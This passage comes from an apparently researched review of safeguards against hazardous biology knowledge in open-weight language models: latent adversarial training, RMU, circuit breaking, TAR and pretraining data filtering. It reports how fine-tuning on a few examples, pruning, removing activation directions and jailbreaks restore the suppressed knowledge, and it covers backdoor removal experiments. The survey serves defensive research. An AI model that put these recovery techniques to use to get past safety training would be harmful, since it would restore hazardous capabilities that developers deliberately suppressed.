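| GA-LAT | 56.6 | 32.1 | 26.9 | 55.4 | 29.6 | 40.0 |
| RMU | 59.2 | 35.8 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 28.4 | 35.0 |
| RMU-LAT | 58.0 | 33.7 | 25.0 | 43.0 | 24.4 | 31.0 |

Before any attack, LAT clearly helped GA and RMU suppress biology knowledge. It lowered the WMDP-Bio score by about 10 points for GA and 7 for RMU, which left both models close to the 25% that guessing would give. Its effect on cybersecurity was smaller, at half a point for GA and 4 points for RMU.

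The side effects differed between the two methods. RMU-LAT scored slightly lower than RMU, by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 points on AGIEval. GA-LAT scored higher than GA on both tests, with a gain of 8.6 points on MMLU. In describing GA-LAT, Sheshadri's team mention that they mixed in batches from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, to stabilise training. If plain GA was trained without those batches, they could account for part of the gain.

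The Harry Potter experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat and built on *Who's Harry Potter*, a method that fine-tunes a model on a version of the books with the distinctive names and details replaced by generic ones. The team's variant also trained the model to predict the original text badly, and they tested it with and without LAT. GPT-4 scored the model's continuations from 0 to 1 for how much knowledge of the books they showed. When the prompt contained a summary of the series, the untreated model scored 0.58, the variant without LAT 0.12 and the variant with LAT 0.04. LAT also gave the lowest score on the other four versions of the test, which included questions in Spanish and a jailbreak prompt. MMLU fell from 46.7% for the untreated model to 45.6% without LAT and 43.9% with it. All five versions of the test attacked the model through its prompt, so they don't show whether LAT helps against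 fine-tuning.

### Relearning from two examples

To attack the Zephyr models, Sheshadri and colleagues drew two passages at random from the relevant forget set and fine-tuned the unlearned model on that pair for up to 20 steps. They tested the model after 5, 10 and 20 steps and reported the highest score. Among the attacks from ten earlier papers that O'Brien and colleagues compared with their own, this one used the fewest examples.

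It was still enough to undo GA completely on biology, where the score rose from 37.4% to 63.0%, slightly above the untreated model's score. Two passages can't contain the answers to hundreds of different biology questions, so the model must have kept most of the knowledge it appeared to have lost. Jain and colleagues would predict this pattern if unlearning had added a wrapper. RMU was more resistant, but the RMU model still regained 18 points.

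LAT did not prevent relearning. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how far the attack closed the gap between the unlearned model and the original. Averaged over both methods and both subjects, it closed 74.7% of the gap without LAT and 59.9% with it. The researchers concluded that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning.

LAT looks less effective when recovery is measured in points regained. On biology, GA regained 25.6 points and GA-LAT 28.5, while RMU regained 18.4 and RMU-LAT 18.0. Over both subjects, the average was 15.7 points without LAT and 15.9 with it. The attack closed a smaller share of the gap in the LAT models because their lower starting scores made the gap wider.

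After the attack, biology scores were 7 to 8 points lower with LAT. That is a real advantage if it holds up, because an attacker cares about the final score. But it seems to come from suppressing more knowledge at the start, since there is little sign that the knowledge returned more slowly. The result is also uncertain. RMU scored 50.3% with a standard error of 5.8 points, and RMU-LAT scored 43.0% with a standard error of 7.4. The 7.3-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 9.4. For GA, the difference is a little under twice its standard error, with only three runs for each method.

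O'Brien and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with both LAT papers, describe the improvement in tamper resistance as modest. Sheshadri and colleagues called unlearning methods "surprisingly brittle" and wrote that there was much room for improvement against few-shot fine-tuning. An attack with two examples is a weak test of a defence, and Che and colleagues later included RMU with LAT in a benchmark with larger attacks.

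### Jailbreaks and backdoors

LAT has stronger evidence as a defence against attacks that don't change the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues combined it with refusal training and a similar adversary that perturbs the input embeddings. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average success rate across plain harmful requests and five kinds of attack was 19.6% for the original model, 6.0% after refusal training alone and 1.8% with both adversaries added. MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

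On Llama-2-7B-chat, combining refusal training, the embedding adversary and LAT took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. R2D2, an older defence that trains on adversarial text, took more than 6,500 times as much and protected the model less well on average. Most of the improvement on this model came from the embedding adversary, which reduced the average attack success rate from 11.2% with refusal training alone to 1.7%. Adding LAT reduced it to 1.1%.

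Backdoors are a better test of whether the adversary can find behaviour that ordinary training misses. A *backdoor* is a hidden rule, trained into a model, that makes it behave harmfully when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five models with backdoors to prefer harmless answers, without using the triggers. They then scored the models' answers to prompts containing the trigger with a reward model, which gives higher scores to safer answers. The average score was −9.3 before training, −6.3 after ordinary preference training and 1.9 after preference training with LAT. The adversary had apparently pushed the models into something like the state that the trigger produces.

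Casper and colleagues had less consistent results with untargeted LAT. They planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat and then fine-tuned it on harmless text. LAT removed the backdoors better than training against an adversary that perturbed the embeddings with one dataset, and worse with another. In some configurations, LAT made the backdoors more entrenched. Sheshadri's team found that even targeted LAT is difficult to set up, with results that depended heavily on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbations. They tested only models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

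### Circuit breaking with an adversary

CB+LAT, the combination that O'Brien and colleagues built, uses circuit breaking as the outer problem. They placed adversaries at the same six layers as the circuit-breaking adapters, from layer 5 to layer 30. Each training step has two parts:

1. With the weights fixed, the adversaries perturb the activations to draw out the unwanted behaviour, and improve their perturbations over 4 steps of optimisation.
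2. With the perturbations in place, the training program computes the circuit-breaking loss and updates the adapters.

Each inner step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so a batch of hazardous text takes about five such passes, compared with one for plain circuit breaking.

In the two-number example of rerouting, circuit breaking turns the original activation (3, 4) into (−4, 3). The rerouting loss is then 0, so plain circuit breaking makes no further change. An adversary with a bound of 0.5 can push the new activation back towards the original, to (−3.7, 3.4). This raises its cosine similarity with (3, 4) to about 0.1, and the loss is no longer 0. To keep the loss at 0 under every such push, training has to rotate the activation slightly past the right angle, leaving a margin of 0.5. The actual effect is less simple because real adversaries try to change the model's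 output and act on several layers at once.

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking (CB) suppressed biology knowledge about equally well overall with or without latent adversarial training (LAT), although CB+LAT tended to resist some prompt-based attacks more strongly.

They also remark that CB+LAT resembles TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Both have an inner adversary and an outer defender. The main difference is that TAR's adversary changes the weights, as a real attacker would, while the adversaries in CB+LAT change only the activations. CB+LAT's adversaries can therefore approximate fine-tuning only to the extent that its effects resemble a bounded shift in those activations.

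## How few fine-tuning steps bring the suppressed knowledge back?

A few dozen steps of fine-tuning restore most of the suppressed biology knowledge for nearly every unlearning method researchers have attacked, including circuit breaking. For many methods, a single step restores more than half. The main evidence is a 2025 benchmark by Che and colleagues, which tested eight methods against the same attacks.

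### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method separately and saved eight checkpoints per method, which are copies of the model at successive stages of training. They also included a model that the developers of TAR had already released, for a total of 65 models.

The methods included circuit breaking in its main form, representation rerouting (RR), as well as TAR and RMU with and without latent adversarial training (LAT). The other four were:

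- GradDiff, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well.
- RepNoise, which makes the activations on harmful text resemble random noise.
- ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge.
- PB&J, which projects activations in directions chosen to harm performance on the forget set.

Each model faced 11 attacks, five that worked through the prompt and six that tampered with the model itself. Two of the tampering attacks perturbed embeddings or activations, and one pruned the model, which means deleting the weights that seem to matter least. The other three were fine-tuning attacks: one changed all the weights, one used LoRA, and a benign one used LoRA on Wikipedia text. The two adversarial fine-tuning attacks trained the model on biology papers, either hazardous ones from the WMDP forget set or non-hazardous ones from the WMDP retain set.

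The researchers ran nine versions of the fine-tuning attacks. Four exceeded the stated limit of 16 steps and 128 examples, so some of the highest scores may come from longer attacks. Even the largest used only 400 examples, or at most about 205,000 tokens.

Fine-tuning also took much less computation than searching for a prompt. By the researchers' count, a fine-tuning attack took 1 to 16 forward passes and as many backward passes, while GCG, which uses gradients to search for an adversarial string, took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes.

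### How much came back

For each method, Che and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score. This score is the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy minus any loss of general ability, scaled so that a perfect method would score 1 and the untreated model scores 0. TAR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 0.42, nearly as much as RR did, but it also lowered the weighted average of the general tests by 0.38. Its unlearning score was therefore only (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45, or about 0.09.

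The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how much of the lost accuracy the best tampering attack restored, with the loss measured from the untreated model's 70%. RR, for example, lost 44 points and regained 40, or 91% of the loss.

| Method | Unlearning score | Before attack | After best tampering attack | Points regained | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
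| RR | 0.96 | 26 | 66 | 40 | 91% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24 | 71 | 47 | 102% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31 | 64 | 33 | 85% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26 | 57 | 31 | 70% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29 | 65 | 36 | 88% |
| RMU+LAT | 0.73 | 32 | 64 | 32 | 84% |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 25 | 67 | 42 | 93% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28 | 36 | 8 | 19% |

Fine-tuning undid at least 70% of the effect of seven of the eight methods. Prompt-based attacks did far less damage, adding 1 to 14 points. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt-based attack. The UK AI Security Institute contributed another prompt-based attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

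TAR was the exception, but its models often had trouble writing fluent sentences. On the MT-Bench conversation test, the TAR model scored 1.2 out of 10, against 7.8 for the untreated model, so Che and colleagues called its resistance unremarkable. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes the same pattern in 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Under a modest relearning attack, a version treated with RMU regained an average of 27 points across biology and cybersecurity. In the versions that regained little after substantial changes, general behaviour had already collapsed.

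Fine-tuning also defeated circuit breaking at its original task, preventing jailbreaks. In a separate experiment, Che and colleagues attacked nine chat models, including the circuit-broken Llama-3 model that Zou and colleagues had released. The fine-tuning attacks used 16 or 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests and ran for 2 to 16 steps. Every safety-trained model became more compliant under attack, and fine-tuning was among the most effective methods.

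### A single step on harmless biology

The smallest attack in the benchmark was a single weight update computed from 64 passages. It raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points on six of the eight methods. No method had lowered accuracy by more than 46 points, so the attack recovered over half of the lost accuracy in each of those six cases. TAR was not among the six, because no attack raised its score by that much. At most one of the other seven methods, which include circuit breaking, can therefore have avoided a gain that large.

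The 64 passages came from the retain set of non-hazardous biology. An attacker could copy this attack without any hazardous text, so keeping such text out of circulation would not prevent it.

Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by which models they succeeded on. Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia fell into the same group as pruning and gradient-free prompt attacks, while adversarial fine-tuning was separate. Models that were vulnerable to simple prompts also tended to be vulnerable to benign fine-tuning, but neither result was a good predictor of how well a model would resist fine-tuning on biology papers.

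Harmless biology may have worked so well because of how the models were unlearned. All eight methods used Wikipedia as their retain set, so training had kept the models' behaviour on Wikipedia close to the original. When an attacker fine-tunes on more Wikipedia text, the model already predicts it about as well as it did before unlearning, so the weights change little. Non-hazardous biology was in neither the retain set nor the forget set. Unlearning had probably damaged the model's knowledge of it along with the hazardous knowledge, and fine-tuning that repairs the harmless knowledge may also restore much of the hazardous knowledge. This explanation is inferred from the training data, and the benchmark did not test it by varying the retain set.

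### A high unlearning score is not tamper resistance

RR had the best unlearning score of the eight methods, but only the sixth-lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy after the best tampering attack. RMU, RMU+LAT, RepNoise, PB&J and the barely fluent TAR model all ended lower. The unlearning score uses only measurements taken before any attack, so it does not measure resistance to tampering.

Later work by O'Brien and colleagues cites the benchmark as finding that circuit breaking is the state of the art for tamper resistance. But in the benchmark, fine-tuning undid about nine tenths of circuit breaking's effect. The results support the narrower claim that circuit breaking is an excellent defence against prompts and does little damage to the rest of the model. Under the best prompt-based attack, RR's accuracy rose only to 28%, and the one model that stayed lower, GradDiff, had lost most of its fluency.

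The evidence is too weak to conclude that RMU is the better defence for an open-weight model. The 9-point gap between RMU (57%) and RR (66%) comes from one selected checkpoint for each method, and the results table gives no margins of error. In the earlier test by Sheshadri and colleagues, RMU's accuracy after relearning had a standard error of 5.8 points, so the gap could be partly chance. It could also depend on the attack settings, since other researchers have recovered far more than 70% of what RMU suppressed, with fewer examples.

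### Why latent adversarial training helped in one test and not in another

In the benchmark, adding LAT to RMU made the outcome worse. The RMU model ended at 57% after the best tampering attack and the RMU+LAT model at 64%. In the earlier relearning test by Sheshadri and colleagues, LAT had lowered the final accuracy by about the same amount. The table compares the two results, in per cent.

| | Before attack | After attack | Points regained |
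|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues: RMU | 31.9 | 50.3 | 18.4 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: RMU+LAT | 25.0 | 43.0 | 18.0 |
| Che and colleagues: RMU | 26 | 57 | 31 |
| Che and colleagues: RMU+LAT | 32 | 64 | 32 |

In each study, the attack restored almost the same number of points with LAT as without it. LAT began about 7 points lower than plain RMU in one study and 6 points higher in the other, and these gaps were almost unchanged after the attack.

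Differences in the models or training settings may explain why LAT suppressed more knowledge in one study and less in the other. Sheshadri and colleagues used Zephyr-7B, while Che and colleagues used a different model, but the training settings may matter more. Che and colleagues list the same layers, learning rate, batch size and loss weights for RMU with and without LAT. An adversary that keeps bringing the knowledge back makes the model's task harder, so the same training might suppress less of it. Their RMU+LAT model also kept slightly more of its general knowledge and conversational ability than the RMU model, as one would expect if training had changed it less.

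The attacks were also very different. The earlier one used only two passages, while the benchmark reports the most successful of a set of tampering attacks that used up to 400 examples. The benchmark's attacks restored 31 points to RMU, compared with 18 in the earlier study. LAT may help against the smallest attacks and fail against larger ones, but these two studies can't show that because their starting points were so different.

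### Does the attack teach the knowledge or uncover it?

Fine-tuning on biology papers might teach a model knowledge that unlearning had removed, or it might restore the use of knowledge that was still in the weights. The difference matters to a developer because an attacker who has to reteach the knowledge needs good hazardous texts, and more of them to recover more. If the knowledge is still in the weights, a few texts of the right general kind may be enough to recover all of it at once.

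The gain from a single step is hard to explain as new learning. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, so a gain of 25 points means about 318 more correct answers. A model is very unlikely to learn that many from 64 short passages of non-hazardous biology in one update. The untreated model's accuracy rose only from 70% to 71% under the best tampering attack, so the attackers' data added little to what an intact model already knew.

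A gain on the test could still come from something other than knowledge, such as practice with the question format. To separate these explanations, researchers have to test the model on facts it could not have learned from the attacker's data.

### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed such an experiment. They started with a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact only if the weights would have come out the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the true year been 1949. In symbols, if *Y* is the correct answer and *U*(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, then

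*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about the other.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so the researchers estimated it with an attack. They collected independent facts, such as the years of unconnected events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They gave the attacker 628 of the facts to train on and tested the model on 157 others. Knowing the date of one event doesn't help anyone guess the date of another, so any accuracy regained on the 157 must come from information still in the weights.

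The main model was Llama 3 8B. Besides dates, the tests covered school and university subjects from MMLU and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and training on incorrect answers. Unlearning used plain text, while the fine-tuning attack and the test used multiple-choice questions.

They measured success with a *recovery rate*:

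recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack) / (accuracy of the original model after the same attack).

For knowledge the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, provided that unlearning had reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. This ratio somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing alone scores 25%, but most of the knowledge had still survived. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%. That is 36.6 of the 45 points above guessing, or 81%.

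Two checks make the result more convincing. In the first, they invented names and birth years and ran the attack on a model that had never seen them. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays reached at most 31.2%, so training on some birthdays taught it almost nothing about the rest. In the second, they made sure the facts were present in the model by teaching it the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then training only the second half to hide some of them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and the attack quickly brought it back to 83%.

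When a model had learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the attack's recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods, but stayed high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallower and easier to reverse. A defence that looks good on invented facts may therefore do much worse on knowledge from pretraining, which is the kind that matters for hazardous biology.

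Even when RMU was strengthened until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the attack still restored much of the accuracy on the dates. A model can therefore hold recoverable knowledge even when its general ability is badly damaged. If a small attack fails on such a model, the attack may have been too small to recover the knowledge.

This attack was larger than those in the 2025 benchmark, at up to 1,570 steps according to O'Brien and colleagues. It was designed to test whether the knowledge remained, so it gives little idea of how few steps an attacker would need. The study did not test circuit breaking, and the researchers who designed the attack warn that it could miss facts that are hidden separately, each in a different part of the network.

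### Five hazardous examples, or ten harmless ones

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) had tried much smaller attacks the month before, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They used Zephyr-7B to compare refusal training with two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO (a more controlled relative of gradient ascent). For refusal training they used DPO, which teaches a model to prefer one answer, here a refusal, to another. The untreated model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio.

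| Method | Before attack | After 5 forget-set examples | After 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 62.4 | 61.6 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 47.4 | 52.7 |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

Each attack made three passes through its examples, training on one at a time, so five examples took 15 steps and ten took 30. Five hazardous examples restored 94% of the knowledge RMU had suppressed, and ten harmless ones restored 92%. With 1,000 examples from the retain set, all three models recovered completely.

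On this measure, RMU was less robust than refusal training, the kind of safeguard that unlearning was supposed to improve on. NPO was the most robust, but it had also lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 52.1%. The retain-set examples, which Łucki and colleagues describe as unrelated to the hazardous knowledge, were still about biology, like the passages in the single-step attack. In the models for which harmless text was most effective, text on the same general subject may have been enough to bring the knowledge back.

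The same researchers also recovered knowledge without any fine-tuning. For RMU, they identified a direction in the activations at each layer that separated the unlearned model from the original, then removed that direction as the model ran. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights instead raised accuracy to 54.0%. Deleting weights can't add knowledge of biology, so the knowledge must have been in the weights that remained. Removing the directions did require activations from the original model, but a version without them still reached 52.5% to 54.6%.

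Łucki and colleagues suggested that circuit breaking was more promising for open models than RMU's random noise. The benchmark tested this within months, and the attackers regained 91% of what circuit breaking had suppressed.

### Objections to fine-tuning as a test

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that experiments like these can overstate how much knowledge a model has kept. They fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors and tested it on questions about other invented authors. The model was older than the dataset, so it could not have known about any of them before fine-tuning, but its accuracy on the second group still improved considerably. The questions evidently contained patterns that gave away some of the answers.

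Feng and colleagues also found that the result depends on the scoring method. The usual method takes the letter, A to D, to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. By this measure, models that had unlearned WMDP-Bio returned to about their original accuracy after fine-tuning. Accuracy recovered less, especially after NPO, when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each answer. An attacker wants usable explanations, and a model that picks the right letter may not be able to give one.

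These objections cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the conclusion that knowledge survives. Deeb and Roger ran the same attack on the original model and the unlearned one, so any benefit from practising the format should have raised both scores. Their control with invented birthdays scored only about six points above guessing. That control covered only the birthdays, though, so patterns specific to the WMDP questions could still account for part of the recovery on WMDP. The 2025 benchmark had no comparison model that never had the knowledge, so its results don't show how much of the 91% is real recovery.

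Newer experiments suggest that a small attack's success depends on the text used. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that models treated with methods related to RMU recovered fully after fine-tuning on a few samples from the forget set or closely related to it, but fine-tuning on unrelated samples failed. Training on one of the two WMDP subjects, biology or cybersecurity, also brought back knowledge of the other. A few biology texts can't teach a model about software vulnerabilities, so this recovery must come largely from undoing a mechanism that suppressed both subjects.

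How easily the knowledge returns may depend on whether the fine-tuning data resembles the unlearning data in form as well as subject. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to need fewer samples when the attacker's data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), which studies how harmless data can restore forgotten content, identifies syntax as the overlooked cause.

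A model may still hold suppressed knowledge when an attack with harmless text fails to recover it. In a small controlled experiment, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model so that it no longer produced a memorised secret. The secret's probability stayed below 0.3% after fifty steps of training on related background text, but one step of training on the secret itself brought it back. That step could have taught the model the secret afresh, but a probe could already read the secret perfectly from the edited model's activations before the step.

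## How is hazardous knowledge kept out by filtering the training data?

Developers remove documents about a hazardous subject from the training data before pretraining, so that the model has little chance to learn it. An attacker who fine-tunes the model then has no suppressed knowledge to recover and would have to teach the model the subject, which should take more text and training.

In principle, filtering can meet Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal. If no training document states or implies a fact, changing that fact would not change the data, and so would not change the weights. In practice, filtering only comes close, because filters miss documents and a model can infer some facts from others.

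A model trained without some knowledge can still learn it later, as the comparison model in Jain and colleagues' story experiment did. O'Brien and colleagues therefore don't expect filtering to withstand fine-tuning on unlimited good data, but they hope it will be enough against attackers who have little data.

### A word list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues check every document with a fast test and use a slower one only on the documents that fail it, because running a large language model over hundreds of millions of documents would cost too much.

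The test that takes little compute is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to extract scientific terms that are unlikely to appear in general text from 15,231 papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. They then used Llama to recheck each term for relevance to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers came from the forget set.

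A program searches every document for these terms. It accepts documents that contain fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the pretraining data, and can send the rest to a classifier. The list is broad (a published random sample includes "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells"), so plenty of harmless biology documents contain at least two of the terms.

The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a document contains the kind of knowledge WMDP-Bio tests. Their expert-labelled examples were all scientific papers, but most of the training data being filtered comes from the web. So they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added web documents that Llama had labelled. They trained the classifier on 198,184 documents in total.

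The classifier rejects a document if any part of it scores above 0.0105, so it can reject a document even when it rates every part as 98% likely to be harmless.

The table shows three of the ways the researchers combined the two tests. *Annealing* is a final phase of training on selected text, with a larger share of science and of instructions paired with answers.

| Filter | Test in pretraining | Test in annealing | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
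|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | blocklist only | blocklist only | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak | blocklist only | blocklist, then classifier | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Extra weak | blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The pretraining data contained about 410 million documents, so the strong and weak filters each removed about 34.5 million. The extra weak filter removed only a ninth as many, because it rejects a document only if the classifier rates some part of it as more likely hazardous than not. By the classifier's estimates, about eight in nine of the documents that the blocklist removed were probably harmless.

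Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. A version that used the classifier in both phases took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, including the work of building the filter, which is 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. The overhead was larger in processor time. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 data-centre processors, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours, while training a model took about 15,600. Filtering evidently used the processors much less efficiently than training did. However, a developer can reuse one filtered dataset for many models.

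### Models that differ only in their data

O'Brien and colleagues trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of annealing text. The filtered datasets were smaller, so training on them used some documents twice to reach the same total. All the models had the same architecture and training settings, so differences in their knowledge should come from differences in their data, apart from the randomness of training.

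The models contain much less knowledge than the best open-weight models of their size. The one trained on unfiltered data scored 52.8% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 72.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers stopped training when the model reached about 50% on that test and used the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments. They also skipped chat training because they planned to test the models with single questions.

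### Two stricter tests

WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when O'Brien and colleagues showed them the four possible answers without the question. A filtered model could therefore score well above the 25% expected from guessing while knowing little of the biology, so the researchers made two stricter versions of the test.

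*Robust MCQA* (multiple-choice question answering) leaves out the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the answer options alone, and keeps the other 868. A question stays in if even one of the three models got it wrong, so the screening is incomplete. The published scores imply that the three models could still answer between 27% and 34% of the remaining questions from the options alone.

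*Verified Cloze* takes the options out of the prompt. The model sees only the question, and the test measures how probable it finds the text of each possible answer. A long answer has a low total probability just because it has more tokens, so the test uses the average per token. For an answer *a* with *n* tokens, the score is

(1/*n*) Σₜ log *p*(*a*ₜ | question, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁).

If the model gives each token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.2, and each token of a six-token answer 0.4, the total probabilities are 0.04 and about 0.004, which favours the short answer. The average log-probabilities per token are −1.6 and −0.9, which favours the long one, as it should. The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, leaving 1,076.

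### Scores before any attack

On the robust questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strong-filter model 34.7% and the weak-filter model 33.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so each filter removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The 0.8-point gap between the two filters is within sampling error, since a score on 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

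Scores fell even further on the 405 questions that the researchers had dropped, from 73.3% to 49.1% with the strong filter and 56.8% with the weak one. Picking the right answer from the options alone apparently also requires some knowledge of biology.

EleutherAI lists scores for all the released models, including those with circuit breaking (CB) and CB+LAT. The percentages below come from that list and differ from the ones above by up to 0.7 points. The last column is the average of MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

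| Model | Robust MCQA | Verified Cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Extra weak filter | 38.0 | 29.4 | 44.1 | 55.8 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Unfiltered, CB | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 | 54.1 |
| Unfiltered, CB+LAT | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 56.4 |

The strong filter reduced the model's score on the cloze test to the level of guessing. Both filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above guessing on multiple choice, but some of that margin may come from skill at eliminating options, given how well the three larger models scored without seeing the questions.

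The filtered models might also have done badly because they had seen fewer biology questions in this format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those that contained blocklist terms. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at just under 10 points, so lack of practice is an unlikely explanation.

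Filtering barely changed general ability. The weak-filter model's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. These models' LAMBADA scores vary a lot, so the higher average does not show that filtering makes a model better.

The extra weak filter reduced scores on the two biology tests by about three fifths as much as the strong filter, on average, while removing far fewer documents. Most of the benefit seems to come from removing the documents that are easiest to identify.

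Before any attack, circuit breaking did at least as well as filtering. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that CB methods are slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering is slightly better on cloze questions. EleutherAI's figures support this for plain CB, but CB+LAT ties with the strong filter and beats the weak filter on the cloze test. CB and CB+LAT can also be added to a finished model, whereas filtering requires a new pretraining run. The main argument for filtering is that it resists fine-tuning much better.

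### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from the pretraining data.

They compared six ways of spotting such text, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet about each document. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on a test set written by language models, with an F1 of 0.96. F1 combines the share of hazardous documents that a classifier finds with the share of the documents it flags that are hazardous, and its maximum is 1. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole pretraining dataset.

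The ranking did not carry over to pretraining. A two-step filter that combined the small classifier with Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly raised the trained model's score on CBRN questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A classifier's score on labelled examples can therefore be a poor guide to what a model learns from the filtered data.

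With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because it removes 2.9 of the 8.7 points above random guessing. At the chosen threshold, scores did not drop significantly on tests of general knowledge, code, prose and mathematics, or on tests of chemistry and biology, the subjects most at risk from overly aggressive filtering.

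This effect is smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found, but the models, questions and thresholds differ, so the comparison doesn't show whose filter is better. The unfiltered model also had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune their filtered models and left that to future work.

### What a filter gets wrong

Some hazardous documents always get through. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but this figure is probably too high. The test's web documents had all been flagged by the blocklist already, so the test could not reveal any that it missed on the web. The researchers didn't measure the filter's accuracy on the real training data. As with unlearning, building the defence from the WMDP-Bio forget set probably also inflates its score on this test.

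Errors in the other direction are easier to see. When the labelled test included web documents, only 44% of those flagged by the blocklist were hazardous. Even the weak filter, with its second check, removed from the annealing data:

- a news report about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic
- a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short
- a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering

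The filter also removes ordinary medical texts. Random samples of the rejected documents include a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. This loss barely shows in general benchmark scores. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their test of harmless biology because it overlaps too much with WMDP-Bio. Their scores therefore can't show how much useful knowledge a doctor or vaccine researcher would lose.

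A better filter would make fewer of these mistakes, but some of the overlap between hazardous and harmless text is inherent in the subject. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that the two kinds of knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so keywords can't separate them. It proposes keeping the hazardous sentences in the training data and putting a special marker in front of them. Chen and colleagues object to this general approach because the model still learns the hazardous knowledge, and a jailbreak might then extract it. The objection is stronger for an open-weight model, because an attacker can also fine-tune it.

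Another alternative is to confine the hazardous knowledge to a small set of parameters that the developer deletes before release. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a single training run can then produce a full model for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else.

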